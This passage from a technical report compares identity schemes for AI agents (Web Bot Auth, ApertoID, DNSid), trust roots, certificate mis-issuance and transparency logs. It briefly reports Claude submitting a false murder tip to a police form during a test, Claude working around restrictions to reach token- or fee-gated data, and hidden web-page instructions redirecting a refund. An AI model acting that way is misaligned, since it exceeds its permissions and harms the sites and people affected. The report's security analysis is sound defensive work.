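The first record is the policy, which can be "reject", "warn" or "none". Its "rua" tag gives an address for reports, as in DMARC. The second record declares one agent and gives its web address, public key and expiry time. The label "refunds" is a selector, as in DKIM. The "type" tag indicates whether the agent is an AI, a human-operated tool or a mixture.

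When the airline receives a refund request that claims to come from the "refunds" agent of bank.example, it takes these steps:

1. Fetch the bank's policy record. If there isn't one, the bank doesn't use ApertoID and the check ends.
2. Fetch the record for "refunds". If it is missing, the request fails.
3. Fail the request if the record marks the agent as revoked or its key has expired.
4. Compare the agent's web address with the one in the record.
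5. Compare the key that the agent presents with the one in the record.

A companion draft defines a signature that the agent attaches to each request to prove that it holds the private key.

The airline uses the claimed domain to find the key, so it never has to compare a signing domain with a claimed domain. It doesn't need a tree walk either, because it always looks under the exact domain in the claim. Step 5 fails if a forger claims to be the bank's "refunds" agent but signs with his own key, and step 2 fails if he invents an agent called "payments". In either case, the bank asks the airline, through its policy, to reject the request.

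This protection depends on the signature. Under the DNS procedure alone, the airline skips step 5 if the agent doesn't present a key, so an impostor might pass by giving the right web address. Ferro acknowledges that without signatures a site can confirm that the bank has authorised an agent at that address, but not that the request came from that agent. A site that pays refunds would have to require a signature.

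The policy is also harder to enforce than DMARC's, because a web request has no equivalent of the From field to show whose policy applies. If an impostor leaves out the ApertoID signature and writes "I am the bank's assistant" in the body, the airline's software may have no selector to look up. The software can find out that bank.example publishes a policy, but not which agent to check.

### How ApertoID authorises an outside agent

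A bank that hires an outside platform to run its agent can say so in the DNS by using the "include" tag:

```
support._apertoid.bank.example TXT
  "v=APERTOID1; include=bank-agent._apertoid.platform.example"
```

The airline follows this reference to the platform's record and gets the web address and key there. The platform can replace the key without asking the bank to change anything. The bank can end the arrangement by marking its own record as revoked.

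With "include", the airline can see that the bank authorised the agent and that the platform runs it. Email still has no generally accepted equivalent.

If the bank and a shop both authorise the platform by including the same platform record, one key can sign for either of them. Only the platform's internal checks stop the shop's agent from claiming to act for the bank. The platform can prevent such impersonation by giving each customer a separate record and key.

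Ferro limits the length of a series of "include" references so that nobody can force a site to make endless queries. If any record in the series marks an agent as revoked, the site must stop there and treat the agent as unauthorised. Revocation can still take up to an hour to reach every site, because sites may store an ordinary record for that long.

### DNSid: two domains and two signatures

DNSid gives every agent its own domain name, which can differ from that of the organisation responsible for it. Ihsanullah (2026), in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*, calls this organisation the accountable entity. Suppose that the bank takes responsibility for an agent at refunds.platform.example. The agent's record might look like this:

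```
_dnsid.refunds.platform.example TXT
  "v=DNSid1; gi=bank.example;
   ek=https://bank.example/dnsid/entity-keys.json;
   ku=https://refunds.platform.example/dnsid/op-keys.json;
   lr=...; su=https://refunds.platform.example/dnsid/status;
   sg=..."
```

The "gi" tag names the accountable entity. The "ek" tag gives the location of the bank's public key, which must be on bank.example or one of its subdomains. The "ku" tag does the same for the agent's key, which must be at the agent's own name. The "sg" tag holds the bank's signature on the rest of the record. The other two tags, "lr" and "su", point to a permanent log of the agent's history and to its current status.

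DMARC would treat refunds.platform.example and bank.example as different organisations, so the comparison would fail. DNSid replaces the comparison with a statement signed by both sides. When the bank takes responsibility for the agent, the log records the agent's name, the bank's name and both public keys. The bank signs this entry, and it is countersigned with the agent's key.

Each signature prevents a different kind of false claim. Without the bank's signature, the owner of crook.example could put "gi=bank.example" in his agent's record and make the bank accountable for the agent. Without the agent's signature, the bank could claim a well-regarded agent as its own when someone else built and ran it.

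When the agent asks for a refund, the airline follows these steps:

1. Fetch the DNSid record at the agent's name.
2. Fetch the bank's key from bank.example and check the bank's signature on the record.
3. Make an encrypted connection to the agent's name and check its certificate.
4. Get the log entry that both sides signed, check both signatures, and confirm that it matches the current record and keys.
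5. Ask the status service whether the agent is active.

If the status service doesn't answer, the airline can't report the agent as verified.

These steps establish which organisation is responsible for the agent at that name, but they don't show that the agent sent this refund request. DNSid leaves that to other protocols. The agent could perhaps use Web Bot Auth to sign the request with the key that the "ku" tag points to, which would let the airline connect the request to the bank.

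DNSid is more demanding than ApertoID. With ApertoID, the airline makes two DNS queries, or three if there is an "include" tag, and then checks a signature. DNSid requires a DNS query and information from at least four other places. Strangers also can't yet carry out the two-sided check using only the draft, because Ihsanullah leaves the format of the log to later specifications.

The name in the "gi" tag may not be informative either. A company can register a meaningless domain such as agent-7f3a9c2b.example and use it as both the agent's name and the accountable entity. The airline might then need help from the domain's registrar, or a court, to find out which company registered it. Ihsanullah presents this as a deliberate privacy feature, and considers the privacy strongest when each agent has a separately registered domain. He works for Identity Digital, a company that operates top-level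 domains and would benefit if agents needed many new domain names.

The main differences between the three schemes are:

| | Web Bot Auth | ApertoID | DNSid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the site verifies | The address of the signer's key directory | The domain that the agent claims to represent | The agent's domain and the accountable entity's domain |
| How an organisation authorises an outside agent | Not covered | An "include" tag in its DNS record | Signatures from both sides |
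| Published policy for failed requests | None | Reject, warn or none | None |
| Reports to the named organisation | None | Optional, in a format not yet defined | None |

### Who gets named when an agent acts for a user

So far the agent has belonged to the bank. A harder case is an agent that a private person uses. Suppose that Ana, one of the bank's customers, asks a general-purpose assistant to get her a refund for a cancelled flight. A company at platform.example runs the assistant, using a model from the laboratory at lab.example. The airline receives the request. It might want to know about Ana, the platform or the laboratory, but each scheme mainly identifies the platform:

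| Scheme | Ana | The platform | The laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Not named | Named as the signer | Not named |
| ApertoID | Named only if she has her own domain and authorises the agent there | Named | Not named |
| DNSid | Appears only in the platform's internal records | Named as the accountable entity | Not named |

Ihsanullah states that when a platform hosts agents for its users, the accountable entity is the organisation that registered the platform's domain, and the platform has to work out from its own records which user was responsible. The accountable entity must always be a person or an organisation, never another agent.

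Meunier and Major reach a similar result for privacy reasons. Web Bot Auth doesn't authenticate human users, and they warn that websites could track a person through a key tied to that person alone. They suggest that a key represent a role, a company or an automated service.

Naming the platform is useful because the platform can stop the agent and probably knows who Ana is, and the airline can contact it if something goes wrong. But all its users then share one reputation. If a few of them flood the airline with false claims, the airline may block platform.example, and Ana's honest request will fail too. Small businesses that share a mail server face the same risk.

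The platform may also hire another company to run its agents' browser. Web Bot Auth allows for this by letting a request carry two signatures. The browser company's signature can cover the platform's, which shows that the browser company forwarded a request the platform had already signed. Meunier and Major caution that this isn't evidence that the platform authorised the browser company to act for it.

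None of the three schemes identifies the model's developer unless the developer also runs the agent. In Philadelphia, Anthropic both developed the model and ran the test, so any of the schemes could have led the police to Anthropic, provided the test software used one of the company's keys. Anthropic also sells Claude Haiku 4.5 to other businesses. If one of those businesses had run the same test under its own name, the signature would have identified that business, and the police would have had to ask it whose model it used.

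### Why a correctly identified agent may still do harm

A site that knows who sent a request still has to decide whether to carry it out. Before refunding Ana, the airline has to establish that she owns the ticket, that she asked for the refund, and that the money will go back to her. It can't establish any of this from a valid platform.example signature.

All three drafts leave such decisions to other systems. Ferro discusses an agent that a domain has properly declared but that behaves maliciously or that an attacker has since taken over. The agent will still pass every check because it has the right key and name. For instance, hidden instructions on a web page might cause Ana's assistant to request that the refund go to a stranger's account. The platform would sign the altered request like any other.

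The false murder tip didn't require an attacker. Anthropic had started the test, and its instructions left the model free to submit forms. The model's request was as genuine as any other that the test software sent, so a signature on it would have been valid. Signatures would also have been valid in other cases that Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, including some in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. With signed requests, the sites would have known whom to complain to, but Claude would still have got the data.

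Knowing an agent's identity is still useful to a site that sets its own rules. The police website could let signed agents read its pages but block them from the tip form, or hold their tips until a person had reviewed them. The airline could let Ana's assistant look up flights but require Ana to log in and approve any refund herself. These rules would work only for agents that sign their requests. An operator can avoid them by leaving out the signature, and the site must then use its older methods to guess whether the visitor is a person.

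Reports could also help an honest operator notice mistakes sooner. If the police website had supported ApertoID's reports, and those reports covered requests that pass as well as requests that fail, Anthropic might have learned of the visit within days instead of finding it in its logs ten weeks later. But Ferro has not defined what the reports contain. A daily count of verified requests might show that an Anthropic agent had visited the site, but not that it had submitted a tip.

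## Verifying names that rest on different trust roots

DMARC can treat two matching names as the same party because both are domain names, and a domain name has only one registered owner at a time. An AI output may instead pair a domain with a company name in a certificate, an entry in a register or a chip maker's report. A matching name is much weaker evidence in these cases, because two companies can lawfully share a name. The verifier needs a trustworthy statement that both names belong to one party. For an old output, the verifier must also establish whether that was true when the output was produced.

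### What each trust root vouches for

A trust root is an authority or key that a verifier accepts without further proof. SPF, DKIM and DMARC all rely on the DNS, so DMARC never has to compare names from different systems.

The bank's AI outputs could rest on several trust roots. Its chat window is at bank.example, a name in the DNS. Its video might carry a certificate for "Example Bank, Inc." from an authority on C2PA's list. The cloud company's seal depends on a registrar's key, and a hardware receipt depends on a chip maker's key.

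| Trust root | Who admits a name | What they check | How they withdraw it | What one compromise allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS without DNSSEC | Companies that register domains | That nobody else holds the name | The owner changes the record, or the registration ends | False records for any verifier whose DNS traffic the attacker can alter |
| DNS with DNSSEC | The same companies | The same | The same ways | With the keys of com's operator, false records for any name under com |
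| Web certificate authorities | Any authority that browsers accept | Control of the domain, and sometimes the company's legal identity | The authority revokes the certificate, but many browsers don't check | A certificate for almost any domain |
| C2PA trust list | The authorities C2PA has listed | The company's identity and C2PA's approval of its product | The authority revokes the certificate | Trusted manifests in any company's name |
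| Registrar's key, in Flores's scheme | The registrar | Not yet specified | The registrar marks the entry as revoked | False entries for providers that have no DNS record |
| Chip maker's key | The chip maker | That the chip is genuine | The maker stops vouching for the chip or its software | False reports about which program ran |

DNSSEC lets a verifier detect forged DNS responses by checking a chain of signatures. The operator of the DNS root vouches for the key of each top-level domain, such as com. The operator of com vouches for the key of each signed domain beneath it, and the domain's owner signs the records. A verifier that holds the root's key can check each link in turn.

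DNSSEC doesn't establish who owns a domain, so attacker.example can have validly signed records. The verifier also has to trust the operators higher up the chain. Ihsanullah points out that the operator of a top-level domain could, in principle, change a registrant's records without the registrant's knowledge. DNSid therefore has the accountable entity sign the record with its own key, which the verifier fetches over HTTPS. If the domain doesn't use DNSSEC, the verifier relies mainly on web certificate authorities. If it does, and its DNSSEC signatures fail, the verifier must stop. Ferro doesn't require DNSSEC for ApertoID either, and compares the assurance without it to that of SPF and DKIM.

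Web certificate authorities certify that a key belongs to a domain. *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) explains that an authority typically sends the applicant a random value and checks that it appears in the domain's DNS records or on its website. Browsers accept many authorities, and any of them can normally issue a certificate for any domain, so one careless authority can endanger sites that have never dealt with it.

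The security blog Unmitigated Risk discusses one such failure, in which a certificate was mis-issued for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service. An attacker who had the certificate and could divert Internet traffic might have intercepted DNS queries that users believed were encrypted. Chrome and Firefox would typically have ignored the certificate, because they look for a domain name instead of that address. Several browser makers apply the CCADB policy to certificate authorities, and under it a browser maker can stop accepting an authority that breaks the rules.

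Revoking a single certificate is less effective. Ma and colleagues report that Chrome and Edge don't check whether an authority has revoked a website's certificate. Firefox and Safari can check, but they generally accept the certificate if they get no reply, so an attacker can defeat the check by blocking it.

### Who gets onto the C2PA trust list

In a white paper, C2PA (2025) explains that it set up its own list of certificate authorities, rather than reusing the one browsers accept, because it wanted to control who can issue Content Credentials. An authority joins the list by meeting C2PA's certificate policy. According to C2PA, it may then issue certificates only for products that C2PA's conformance programme has approved. The company behind a product has to sign a legal agreement and supply evidence such as diagrams and documentation.

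The programme began with less scrutiny than this suggests. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a record of a presentation that May, explains that first-phase applicants would declare for themselves that they met the requirements, because audits were complex and the organisers wanted to start quickly.

Verifiers may also disagree about which authorities to trust. Before the programme existed, C2PA used an interim list, which it froze on 1 January 2026. Verifiers may still consult it but must distinguish its certificates from those of approved products. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, C2PA's own public Verify tool still uses the interim list. One verifier could therefore report a file as trusted while another reports it as untrusted, even though both checked the signature correctly.

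Flores's draft has no admission rules to compare with these, because it leaves open who may become a registrar and how a provider obtains an entry. Nobody can yet judge how hard it would be for an impostor to get an entry.

A chip maker's key authenticates a chip and the software it reports, but doesn't identify a company. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected hardware, particularly when they had physical access to the machine, as the cloud company would. Anyone who steals a chip's key can use it to sign reports about software that never ran.

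### Two companies called Stripe

In 2017 the blogger Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", the same name as the well-known payments company registered in Delaware. Comodo, a certificate authority, then issued him an extended validation (EV) certificate, which identifies the legal entity behind a website. *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bramus, 2018) quotes Carroll's account that he paid $100 to incorporate and $77 for the certificate, spent less than an hour on the work, and received the certificate about 48 hours after incorporating.

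Willison (2017) noted in *12th December 2017* that Safari completely hid the address of such a site and displayed "Stripe, Inc" instead. A criminal who copied Carroll would not have needed a convincing domain name.

Everything in the certificate was true. According to the PKI Consortium (2019), an EV certificate identifies a company by its name, place of business and the jurisdiction where it incorporated or registered. Those details distinguished Carroll's company from the payments company, but Safari showed only the name.

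Comodo revoked the certificate in March 2018. GoDaddy, another authority, issued Carroll a new one the next month and then revoked that too. Hardeman (2018), in *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*, started a debate on a Mozilla mailing list about whether the authorities had acted properly:

- Matthew Hardeman argued that the certificate was accurate but still misleading, because most people who know the name Stripe expect the payments company.
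- Jonathan Rudenberg replied that GoDaddy had done nothing wrong in issuing it, since "Corporate entity names are not unique".
- Eric Mill asked what made the payments company more deserving of the name than Carroll's.
- Ryan Sleevi observed that the domain name system has a formal procedure for disputes over names, while certificate authorities were deciding such cases without its transparency or neutrality.

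Comodo CA, now called Sectigo, later apologised for revoking Carroll's certificate, concluded that he had made no known attempt to deceive anyone, and offered him a new certificate (*On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe*, 2018).

Hardeman was right about what readers would think, but revocation is a poor remedy when both companies are entitled to the name. The mistake is comparing only the names. Suppose an impostor incorporates a second "Example Bank, Inc." in another state, gets a certificate for it, and uses the certificate to sign the identity assertion in a video. If he then posts the video from an account called Example Bank, a platform that compares only the two company names would accept him as the bank.

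Adding a state to the comparison doesn't always help, because a company can register in a state other than the one where it incorporated. The Kentucky Secretary of State's *Annual Report* (2019) for the payments company lists "STRIPE, INC." as a Delaware company with a Kentucky registration dated September 2018. "Stripe, Inc., registered in Kentucky" could have meant Carroll's company in 2017 and the payments company in 2019. Software that compares companies needs the state of incorporation and the company's number in that state's register.

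### How to connect names from different systems

One way to link two names is to issue a statement under each that identifies the other. To link bank.example to its C2PA certificate, the bank can publish the certificate's fingerprint in a DNS record under bank.example and use the certificate's private key to sign a statement that names bank.example. A verifier that finds both doesn't have to compare company names.

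Either statement alone would allow false claims. If the DNS record were enough, the owner of crook.example could list a respected news agency's certificate and take credit for its videos. If the signed statement were enough, the impostor with the second Example Bank, Inc. could claim bank.example. DNSid protects the link between an agent's domain and the accountable entity's domain in the same way, by requiring both sides to sign.

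The method also works for hardware, although a chip's report contains no company name by default. The cloud company can publish the protected program's public key under cloud.example, and the program can include cloud.example in its report. Without the name in the report, crook.example could publish the same key, forward its customers' questions to the cloud company's machine and present it as its own.

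The other way is for one authority to check both names. Carroll's certificate reliably linked his company to stripe.ian.sh, because Comodo had confirmed that the company existed and that he controlled the site. The certificate was not evidence that the site was connected to the Delaware company.

IPTC, the news industry body, runs a working example for publishers that sign their content. Under the policy that IPTC (2026) updated on 2 November, IPTC verifies a publisher and gives it a credential. A certificate authority separately confirms that the organisation is real and that the applicant acts for it, then issues a certificate. IPTC adds the certificate to its public list only if these conditions hold:

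- The organisation named in the certificate matches the one in the credential.
- No other organisation on the list uses the same common name in its certificate.
- The publisher uses the certificate only for its own content.

The rule against shared names makes a simple comparison of names safe within the list, because a second publisher called "Example News" would need a certificate under a different common name. The last condition excludes certificates that belong to a software vendor and sign for several organisations. If IPTC listed such a certificate, all the vendor's customers would appear to be verified publishers.

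IPTC can do this because it deals with a limited number of organisations in one industry, and it says its rules may be restrictive in the early stages. A list covering every business that uses a chatbot would need far more staff or weaker checks.

### Accepting either root or requiring both

A verifier with evidence from two trust roots can accept an output if either confirms the name, or insist on both. Suppose an airline can check a refund agent through the DNS and through a separate signed register. Let p be the chance that an attacker compromises the DNS evidence in a given year, and q the chance for the register. If the two are independent, the chance that the attacker can get a forged request accepted is:

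- accepting either root: p + q − pq
- requiring both roots: pq

With p = 0.01 and q = 0.02, these come to 0.0298 and 0.0002, so requiring both makes a successful forgery about 150 times less likely.

The stricter rule also rejects more genuine requests, because some will fail one check through expired records, broken connections or mistakes. Suppose that 5% of genuine requests fail the DNS check and 10% fail the register check, again independently:

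| Rule | Chance that forgeries can pass | Genuine requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DNS only | 1% | 5% |
| Register only | 2% | 10% |
| Either | 2.98% | 0.5% |
| Both | 0.02% | 14.5% |

Which rule is better depends on how much each error costs. If the airline receives 10,000 genuine refund requests a year, requiring both roots rather than just one would wrongly reject 1,400 more of them, which costs $7,000 at $5 of staff time each. But it also lowers the chance of a compromise that lets forgeries through by 2.96 percentage points, so the stricter rule is worthwhile if such a compromise would cost the airline more than about $236,000. The airline could also require both roots for refunds and accept either one for timetable queries, where a forgery does little harm.

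DMARC accepts either SPF or DKIM, largely because forwarding often breaks SPF. Both methods depend on the DNS, so they share a trust root. Suppose p and q cover only the failures peculiar to each method, such as an SPF record that permits too many servers or a stolen DKIM key, and that there is a separate 1% chance that an attacker takes control of the domain's DNS, which defeats both methods. Accepting either method then gives a risk of about 3.95%, and requiring both gives about 1.02%. The combined risk can't fall below the shared 1%, however strong the two methods are.

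Web certificates and the DNS overlap in a similar way. An attacker who controls the DNS records of bank.example can insert the random value that a certificate authority looks for and so obtain a valid certificate. If that always worked, requiring both a DNS record and a web certificate would leave a risk of 1%, fifty times the 0.02% obtained by multiplying the two separate risks. To get the full benefit of two roots, a verifier should choose ones that different people control, where neither relies on the other to admit names.

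Flores intended the DNS and the register to work like this. He argued in his AIDP draft that, if a provider has published a DNS record, an attacker would need both the registrar's key and control of the provider's DNS. That is true only under AIRP, whose DNS record also contains a hash of the provider's keys.

The combination still has two weaknesses. First, a provider that hasn't published a DNS record depends on the registrar alone, and Flores recommends that verifiers tell users when this is the case. Second, if registrars gave an entry to anyone who controlled a domain, an attacker who had taken over a provider's DNS might also be able to get the register changed.

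### When a domain changes hands

A domain name has one owner at a time, but the owner can change. Ma and colleagues describe three ways this happens: the owner can sell or transfer the domain, the registrar can pass it on after it expires, or it can return to the open market, where anyone may register it. Some firms specialise in registering expired domains as soon as they become available.

A domain's former owner may still be able to impersonate the new one, because a certificate can outlast the registration. When Ma and colleagues published their study, a web certificate could last up to 398 days. They found that about 1,200 domains a day changed hands while a former owner still held a valid certificate. They also describe a nearly free version of the attack, in which somebody registers a desirable domain, obtains a long certificate and then returns the domain for a full refund. In their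 simulation, limiting certificates to 90 days reduced stale certificates by 42% to 70%, which they call an optimistic estimate.

The payments company Stripe was exposed to this problem too. *Lost and Found Certificates*, by the security researchers Foster and Ayrey, shows a certificate for stripe.com that spanned two owners of the domain, in 2010 and 2011. In July 2018 they found that 0.45% of the domains they tested had certificates older than the current registration. About a quarter of those had not yet expired. They then bought a domain with an old certificate and asked four authorities to revoke certificates of this kind. One authority's support representative tried to sell them a new certificate instead. When revocation did happen, it took between a day and a few weeks.

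Resale of a domain also lets the new owner forge AI outputs dated before the sale. Suppose a small company signs its chatbot's answers as startup.example and later closes. A criminal buys the domain, publishes a new key under it, and signs an invented answer with a date from when the company was still trading. A verifier that looks up the key today will find the forged answer's signature valid and fail to verify the company's real answers, because the old key is gone. The DNS holds only current records, so the verifier can't use it to check which key was published on the date the answer claims.

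Verifying an old output therefore requires dated evidence of when somebody signed it and who held the key then. A time stamp from an outside service supplies the date. The service receives a hash of the signed data, adds the time and signs the result. C2PA keeps a separate list of services that it trusts to do this. If a camera is offline when it takes a picture, the time stamp can be added later, as long as the camera's certificate hasn't expired. C2PA also recommends storing the certificate authority's confirmation that the certificate was in good standing, so that a verifier doesn't have to request it years later.

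A time-stamping service is another trust root, and a dishonest one could help someone backdate a signature. IPTC keeps expired certificates on its list so that verifiers can still check what a publisher signed while those certificates were valid.

### How transparency logs work

A transparency log is a public record in which new entries go at the end and changes to old ones are detectable, so anyone can hold the operator to what it has recorded. The largest are the Certificate Transparency logs, which record the certificates that public certificate authorities issue. Foster and Ayrey found the old certificates by searching these logs, which held more than a billion entries.

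A typical log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes. For a log with four entries, whose hashes are h1 to h4, the calculation is:

- left = hash(h1, h2)
- right = hash(h3, h4)
- root = hash(left, right)

The operator signs the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies h4 and "left". A verifier hashes the entry, combines the result with h4 to get "right", combines that with "left", and checks that the answer equals the signed root. Changing any entry would change the root. Even for a log of a billion entries, the proof needs only about 30 hashes.

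A dishonest operator could still show different roots to different people. Verifiers can detect this by comparing the roots they received or by relying on independent witnesses who do so.

A log lets a domain's owner discover a false certificate, though it doesn't stop an authority from issuing one. Somebody has to check the log, and Foster and Ayrey warn that an old certificate may not appear in the logs for years. Flores allows verifiers to fetch his register from a transparency log. If registrars had to log every version, a provider could watch for false entries under its own name, and an investigator could find out which keys the provider had used on a given date. The criminal who bought startup.example would be easier to catch, because his key would first appear in the log after the company had closed.

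### DNSid's lifecycle log

DNSid gives each agent a history of this kind. Ihsanullah requires the log to record five types of event:

| Event | Whose key signs it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Issuance | The accountable entity's and the agent's | Both names and both public keys |
| Key rotation | The agent's previous key | The agent's new public key |
| Revocation | The accountable entity's | A forced end, with a reason such as a stolen key |
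| Retirement | The accountable entity's | A planned end |
| Migration | The accountable entity's | A move to a different log |

The log has to preserve the public keys or a lasting reference to them, because a fingerprint would identify an old key but nobody could use it to verify a signature.

Suppose the bank's agent at refunds.platform.example signs a refund request in March. The agent changes its key in June, the bank retires the agent in September, and the airline disputes the refund in December. By then the agent's website may be gone, but the airline can start from the issuance entry, confirm that the bank accepted responsibility, find the key in use in March, and check the request's signature with it. Retiring the agent doesn't invalidate what it signed earlier. If the bank had revoked the agent because of a stolen key, the airline should treat anything signed around the time of the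 theft as suspect.

The log dates the keys but not the request, so whoever kept the March key could use it in July to sign a request dated March. The airline knows when it received the request, but a court might want independent proof, such as a time stamp. Ihsanullah leaves signed receipts for an agent's work to later specifications.

If platform.example lapses and a criminal buys it, he can publish new records for the agent's name but can't continue its history. A key rotation needs a signature from the previous key, which he doesn't have, so he must start with a new issuance entry. Ihsanullah regards a short history as a warning sign in itself.

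An honest change of ownership can look much the same. If another bank takes over Example Bank and assumes responsibility for its agents, DNSid cannot yet transfer their histories. Even if the bank only replaces the key it uses to sign its records, verifiers may treat the agent as newly issued. The log could also disappear, and a verifier could then confirm the agent's past only from saved copies.
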